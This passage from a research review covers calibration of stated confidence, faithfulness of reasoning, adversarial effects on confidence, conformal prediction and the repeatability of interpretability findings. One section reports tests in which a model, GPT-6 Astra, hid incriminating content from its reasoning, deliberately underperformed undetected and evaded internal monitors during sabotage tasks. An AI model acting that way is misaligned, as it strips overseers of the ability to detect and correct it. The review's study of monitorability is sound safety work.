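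Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although they summarise the result as more overconfidence. Calibration worsened on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose a little and the ECE rose much more, and on questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on those questions is zero by definition, so the ECE is the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. If confidence rose just as much on questions the models always got right, longer reasoning made them more confident in general, not only when they were wrong.

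In another experiment, a fresh copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE. Asking the model to look for flaws usually lowered the error, with clear improvements for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90 and 95% nearly doubled.

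The improvements don't show that the reviewers found real flaws. A request to find flaws may lower confidence in every answer, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the reviewers found real flaws or just lowered confidence across the board.

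The two studies' results are mostly consistent, because Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compare them with perfect calibration. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary version and still be badly overconfident. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested had ECEs of 0.195 to 0.288 on NonambigQA, and one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen, rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

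The evidence on whether longer reasoning improves calibration is mixed. Yoon and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning on factual questions and found that calibration improved steadily with more reasoning. But when they forced models to continue past their normal stopping point, calibration did not reliably improve. Perhaps the first round of checking helps, and further reasoning adds little when the model lacks the fact. The studies used different models and questions, so this explanation remains a guess.

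### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for correct answers alone, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward:

R = z − (c − z)²

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57, while stating 0.3 gives 0.21, the lowest possible average.

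This reward should produce calibrated confidence, but Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found an obstacle. Before this training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually tries. If πᵢ is the probability of stating confidence cᵢ, uᵢ is the average reward for doing so and J is the average over all values, the slope that training follows for that value's raw score ηᵢ is

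∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

If the model states 0.3 once in 1,000 answers, the slope is only 0.0005 even when that value earns 0.5 more than average.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. For each question, the model writes 50 answers, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the share that were right and its own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.4, so right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The average target is still 0.4. The model learns the target confidence for every answer but the reasoning only for the right ones. Reinforcement learning then follows as before.

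The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks, the subject used for training, and eight benchmarks from other areas.

| Training | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other areas ECE | Other areas AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
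| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Accuracy did not fall, and CalibSFT also lowered the ECE for four other training methods in both groups of benchmarks. On unfamiliar subjects, the model became much less overconfident but only slightly better at picking out its wrong answers, with AUROC rising by only 0.008 to 0.046. An average ECE of 0.182 is still large for anyone who takes the percentages literally.

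*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. On subjects outside the training data, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.69 and 0.66 respectively. But the training never checks the reasoning. The reward for a right answer is highest when both confidences equal 1, so a model that reaches the right answer through a bad argument learns to state full confidence in the argument. The stated confidence in the reasoning is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the steps are sound.

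Confidence estimates could also improve without the written reasoning becoming more informative. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training seems to sharpen a signal already present in the model, mainly by changing how the late layers turn it into a stated number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes reading confidence from the output probabilities instead of the written number, because trained models still use only a handful of values.

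### Does the reasoning report what caused the answer?

Reasoning can help a model without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether it helps by removing or editing the text and seeing what changes, as Yoon and colleagues did. To test whether it is a faithful report, they need to change a possible cause of the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Suppose a user asks which team Messi plays for and adds that a friend thinks it is Paris Saint-Germain. If the model gives that answer only when the friend's opinion is in the prompt, but its reasoning discusses only Messi's career, the reasoning leaves out what decided the answer, and a reader who sees only the reasoning can't tell.

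Written reasoning can be a more useful account of a model's confidence than of how it reached its answer, as one of Yoon and colleagues' examples shows. Asked a question about ancient Athens, R1-Distill-Qwen considered Pericles, rejected him and answered "Cleisthenes". When the researchers stopped the reasoning at different points, the model answered "Cleisthenes" every time, so it already favoured that answer before it wrote what reads like a search for it. Only its confidence changed, rising when the model checked a detail and falling when it considered Pericles.

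Faithfulness matters most when a model does something its developers would not want. Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can detect such behaviour. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI later reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which was reassuring because it means they can't easily hide anything there.

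That reassurance is weaker for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, but OpenAI's overview does not give these figures.

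OpenAI says that the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flagging system relies on written reasoning, some of that difference could be due to lower monitorability.

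The problem probably extends beyond the tests that encouraged evasion. The model's system card (OpenAI's detailed safety report), as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell on standard evaluations. The card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so longer output does not generally solve the problem.

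These tests examine misbehaviour, not whether a stated confidence of 80% is accurate, but they still limit what readers can conclude from an explanation. Reasoning that reveals a bad motive or an obvious guess is useful evidence, but an explanation that shows neither is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

### How far do small changes move stated confidence?

A stated confidence should change with the chance that the answer is right, but not with wording alone. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested both properties for ten confidence methods on 11 models. Most methods gave similar scores across different wordings of the same prompt and of the same answer. But they also often gave similar scores to answers with different meanings, which suggests that the scores depend more on the question than on the answer.

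Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation that the usual measures can miss this fault. A score based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC had the same weakness with the probes for program correctness.

Deliberate changes have larger effects. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) first tested inputs altered to cause errors, without targeting confidence. Stated confidence fell by at most 5%, which they count as robustness, although accuracy also fell.

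Small changes chosen to lower confidence reduced it by an average of about 20 percentage points in the cases where they worked. For GPT-4o, two kinds of change worked on 38% and 47% of questions and lowered confidence on those questions by 11 to 12 points. Averaged over all questions, confidence fell by only 5 to 7 points. Prompts that asked for a confidence at every reasoning step gave lower confidence even before the changes and were among the easiest to disturb, so asking for more written detail did not make the estimates more robust.

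Three features of the tests limit what these figures show. Some of the prompting methods average several random samples, so a repeated search for lower confidence will sometimes succeed by chance. The tests covered only changes meant to lower confidence, although raising confidence in a wrong answer would usually be more dangerous. None of the four models was a dedicated reasoning model, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to current ones.

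Asking a model for its confidence may even affect its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset when they had to state their confidence. The count alone is weak evidence, since 18 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time, but in some combinations the models became much easier to persuade.

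### What can a reader check?

A reader can sometimes check an argument without knowing whether the model used it to reach the answer. If a model writes that 14 × 14 is 140 + 56 = 196, anyone can confirm the arithmetic, even if the model had retrieved 196 before writing the calculation. A reader can also check a quotation against a document the user supplied. In both cases the written reasoning supports the answer directly, so the stated confidence matters much less.

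When a model answers from factual recall, a sentence like "I don't think it was Pericles" gives readers nothing to verify, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence or look up the answer. The stated confidence is useful as an uncertainty estimate if someone has tested the same model and prompt on similar questions. The written reasoning serves interpretability only where experiments show that it reports the causes that matter. Neither gives much protection against changed inputs, so anyone relying on stated confidence should test it again on the kinds of input they expect.

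## Can a gain on one goal cost another?

A developer could train a model to resist attacks, attach prediction sets to its answers and explain each answer with a separate tool. Cresswell (2025) argues in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that methods for separate goals tend to undermine one another when developers combine them like this. The paper takes fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimation in pairs and describes how a standard method for one can harm the other.

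The table lists the six ways that a gain in robustness, explanation or uncertainty estimation can affect one of the other two. The tool LIME explains one prediction by randomly altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple linear formula to them. The formula's weights show which parts of the input matter most.

| Method for | Can harm | How |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Explanation | Adversarial training changes the features a model learns. This often helps people read image features, but on other data explanations can become less faithful. |
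| Explanation | Robustness | A small input change can alter the explanation without altering the prediction, or make LIME misdescribe the model. |
| Robustness | Uncertainty | Adversarial training makes a model less certain, so its prediction sets grow even on clean inputs. |
| Uncertainty | Robustness | An attacker can break the exchangeability that a coverage guarantee needs, so that sets miss the right answer or become very large. |
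| Explanation | Uncertainty | LIME's results depend on random noise, and explaining a doubtful prediction can make it look certain. |
| Uncertainty | Explanation | A set of incompatible answers is harder to explain than a single answer. |

Only adversarial training changes the model itself. In the other four rows, the added tool has a weakness but the model stays the same. For example, attaching prediction sets to a classifier doesn't make its top answer any easier to attack.

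Cresswell finds harms throughout the pairs and infers that such conflicts are common. This doesn't follow, because the paper deliberately looks only for harms, and a search for benefits might be just as successful. Most of the examples also concern classifiers. Two involve language models: fine-tuning on one topic can weaken a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning to reduce hallucinations can make a model worse at declining to answer. The paper therefore shows that conflicts exist, but not how common they are in language models.

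Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of one goal helping another. They use uncertainty estimates to choose counterfactual explanations, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if you earned £3,000 more". The smallest change that flips a prediction is often closer to an adversarial perturbation than to useful advice, so they look for changes that lead to a case where the model's uncertainty is low. Low aleatoric uncertainty keeps the case away from regions where the classes overlap, and low epistemic uncertainty keeps it close to real data. Their method was competitive with established ones, but they tested it only on tabular data.

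### Larger prediction sets after adversarial training

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) measures how adversarial training affects prediction sets for image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the adversarially trained network classified only about 45% of the attacked training images correctly. The training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network that is wrong this often can lower its loss by spreading its probability more evenly across the classes. The same weights process clean images, so the network will probably be less confident on those too.

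This conformal method adds classes in order of probability until the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a model outputs one class if it gives its top class a probability of 0.92, but four if it gives its top four classes 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.08. Calibration can partly offset this increase in set size, because a model that is less certain everywhere gets a lower threshold. But if the right class has fallen from first place to fifth, the set can only include it by also including the four classes above it.

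The table shows the average number of classes in a set, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Training | Images | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 1.03 | 2.39 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 1.62 | 6.19 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | Almost 10 | Almost 100 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 3.10 | 23.79 |

On clean images, the prediction sets were larger after adversarial training. Under attack, the ordinary model's sets contained almost every class, while the adversarially trained model's sets still ruled out most classes. Qian and Xing (2025) found in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training makes sets smaller. The results here fit that finding because Qian and Xing's argument is about attacked inputs.

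The figures for clean images probably overstate the trade-off. The adversarially trained models' sets covered 97.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 93.3% of clean CIFAR-100 images, well above the 90% target, apparently because the researchers had set the thresholds on attacked images. Thresholds set on clean images would give smaller sets. On CIFAR-10, the model's top class was right for 89.8% of clean images, so sets containing only that class would almost reach the target. On CIFAR-100, the top class was right for only 68.9%, so some sets would need more than one class.

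Training that improves accuracy under attack can also enlarge prediction sets. On photographs of 200 bird species, MART, a more elaborate form of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack from 23.3% to 24.0% but enlarged the average set from 17.8 to 25.0 classes.

Developers can reduce the conflict by training for small sets directly. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to images whose correct class ranked near the top but not first. On clean CIFAR-100 images, this reduced the average set from 6.19 to 5.21 classes, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points and coverage by 0.6. They also tried a penalty on entropy, which sometimes reduced accuracy much more. Added to a training method called TRADES, the penalty reduced the average set under attack from 22.8 to 15.0 classes on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. But accuracy on clean images fell from 69.6% to 57.2%.

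*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) also builds set size into training, using one part of the data to secure coverage and another to keep the sets small. Coverage is easy to achieve if the sets can be any size. In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) found that an earlier method designed to resist attacks gave trivial predictions, including sets containing every class. These experiments all used images, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

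### How repeatable are sparse features?

An explanation of a model is also an estimate, because researchers compute it from a limited sample of text, with particular settings and random starting values. A second attempt may give a different explanation of the same model.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much SAE features depend on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on hidden states from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Every SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the hidden state. The researchers paired each SAE's features one to one with the reference SAE's, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner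 and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

| Model | Type of SAE | Shared, 5 million tokens | Shared, 25 million | Shared, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

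ReLU SAEs are the basic kind described earlier, while BatchTopK SAEs limit how many features are active across a batch of tokens.

The SAEs accurately reconstructed hidden states long before their features became repeatable. On a scale where 0 means the layer's information is lost and 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged, Qwen's BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.984 to 0.987 with 5 million tokens and 0.989 to 0.991 with 500 million. Yet only 1.1% of the features were shared. Low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that another researcher would find the same features.

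The percentages also depend on a strict threshold for counting features as shared. Suppose one SAE has two features at right angles and another has the same pair rotated by 50 degrees within their plane. Each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with its rotated counterpart, so neither counts as shared, although both pairs span the same plane.

Something similar may happen when only the random seed changes. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that recur across seeds. This suggests that the same information can be divided into features in several ways.

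The experiment on data did not include a second 500-million-token SAE trained from another seed for comparison. If two such SAEs shared only half their features, the 47.3% in the table would be close to the highest possible result. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, SAEs converge on the same features if one set of features is uniquely best and training finds it. Without those conditions, more data might not make them converge.

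The differences can affect what a researcher concludes. In one moderately similar pair, the smaller SAE's feature responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while the larger SAE's feature responded to mathematics and code. In a highly similar pair, both features responded to comparative adjectives. A researcher who bases an argument on a named feature should therefore check that it reappears in a newly trained SAE. The check matters less for results such as the biography classifier's improved accuracy, which researchers can measure directly, whatever features the SAE finds.

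### How repeatable are circuits?

A circuit is a small part of a network, usually a set of connections between its components, that accounts for one behaviour. To find one, a researcher replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt and measures how much the output changes. The researcher then averages the changes over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects. Measuring the effects exactly takes a lot of computation, so most methods estimate them from gradients.

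In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated such analyses on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The models had to choose the right verb form, identify the person receiving something or complete a date with a later year. For each of 100 repeats, the researchers drew a new sample of prompts from the original dataset with replacement (bootstrapping). To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one.

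This overlap averaged 0.56 under bootstrapping. If each connection had the same independent chance p of being in the circuit, the expected overlap in a large circuit would be about

p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p)

so an overlap of 0.56 corresponds to each connection appearing in about 72% of repeats.

The overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). These averages don't establish which kind of change matters most, because the paraphrase test left out the verb task. The gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is surprising, because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size. Some other difference between the tests may explain it.

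Choosing a circuit's connections with a cutoff turns small uncertainties about their effects into large differences in which ones are included. Suppose a connection's effect averages 0.20 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The 95% interval for its average is about 0.14 to 0.26, so the connection probably matters. But if the cutoff is 0.20, the connection will be in the circuit in only about half the repeats.

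The choice of method had an even larger effect. Seven variants of the analysis, applied to the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, found circuits with 10 to 33 connections. For six of the variants, the circuit alone gave a different output from the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts. One of those six circuits had 10 connections, another had 28, and the two shared only three. So circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well can give very different explanations of how it works.

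Some variation is real, because a connection can matter more for one prompt than for another. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly, the standard deviation between prompts was often about half the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits and recommends analysing them separately. Its method produced circuits that were at least as stable as those from a standard method and matched the model's behaviour at least as well. Better estimates can therefore remove some of the instability, but a single circuit may still not describe every prompt.

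### Putting an interval on an explanation

A researcher can measure the uncertainty of an explanation by repeating the whole analysis. For a circuit, the researcher resamples the prompts at least 100 times, finds the circuit again each time and counts how often each connection appears. If one connection appears in 97 of 100 repeats and another in 52, only the first is a dependable part of the explanation. For a numerical effect, such as the weight LIME gives to a word, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the repeats is an approximate 95% interval.

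Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8. By the formula above, an overlap of 0.8 would mean that each connection appears in about 89% of repeats.

An interval reflects only what changed between repeats. Resampling prompts doesn't show how much a result depends on the SAE's seed, and measuring that requires training more SAEs. Results also depend on the settings of the analysis. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats circuit discovery under different settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they recur. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes, and the paper tested only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on short factual prompts.

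An explanation can be wrong even when its interval is narrow. For example, a probe that has learned to detect the length of an answer may give nearly the same result on every resample.

### When the explanation changes but the answer doesn't

If an analysis is run twice on the same model and input, the model's computation is the same, apart from any deliberate sampling, so a change in the explanation must come from the analysis. LIME, for instance, can rank words differently from run to run because it alters the input at random. Cresswell cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that the rankings can change considerably. Using more alterations should make the rankings more stable.

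A model may reach the same answer in a different way when the input changes. It might recall that 14 × 14 is 196 when the question uses digits, but calculate it when the question uses words. To check, a researcher can remove the components named in each explanation and see which removals change the answer to each version. If the recall components matter only for digits and the calculation components only for words, both explanations could be right. If the same components matter for both versions, the explanation method is probably too sensitive to wording.

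Redundancy can also make explanations unstable, even in a robust model. Coalson and Hong's training gives a model several mechanisms that can each cause a refusal. Removing one might change nothing, so a test that removes components one at a time could miss them all. Latent adversarial training, by contrast, tends to concentrate refusal in a few directions. Researchers have to remove a redundant model's mechanisms in combination, which makes the model harder to explain, but this is not a reason to make it less robust.

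### Testing one method for several goals

Researchers can easily miss conflicts between goals when they measure only the one they want to improve. Cresswell advises developers to rank their goals before building a system and to test every goal, not only accuracy, after each change. For a method such as ReFAT, that would mean comparing models trained on the same data with and without removal of the refusal direction, and recording the following for both:

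| Goal | Measure on ordinary inputs | Repeat on changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | AUROC for detecting wrong answers, ECE, and set size at equal coverage | Reworded questions, a new subject and inputs chosen to distort the scores |
| Interpretability | Effect of removing a named component, compared with random ones, with an interval | The same component on reworded questions |
| Robustness | Accuracy and correct refusals before any attack | The same measures under ordinary shift and under attacks that adapt to the method |
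| Practical cost | Accuracy, harmless requests answered and computation | The same measures |

Both models should answer the same questions, so that researchers can compare them question by question. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, the new model corrects 60 of the old model's errors and makes 40 new ones. Its accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If the models had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions with around 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and a real gain of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

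Measuring more things also produces more false alarms. If a method has no effect, testing it on 12 independent measures at a 5% significance level still has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of showing at least one statistically significant change. Researchers should therefore choose the main measures in advance and confirm any unexpected harm on new data.

Combining the results into one score can hide a conflict between goals. Kramár and colleagues' overall error for their cyberattack monitors depended heavily on the weight they gave to missed attacks. Reporting the results for each goal separately lets a hospital and a search engine make different choices. A method that improves one goal but harms another is worth using only where the improvement matters more than the harm.

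HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark from Stanford University, measures accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, but not interpretability. Its robustness score is based on accuracy under altered inputs, so a model whose confidence becomes unreliable when the input contains a typing error could still score well on robustness if its answers stay correct.

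SAEBench, a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, measures reconstruction, how well features match known concepts, and the effects of removing features. It doesn't test calibration or resistance to attack. It also doesn't measure the repeatability of features, so Ghosh and colleagues had to measure that separately. To find conflicts among all three goals, researchers would need to run interpretability tests like SAEBench's and tests of calibration and resistance to attack on the same language model, before and after a single change.
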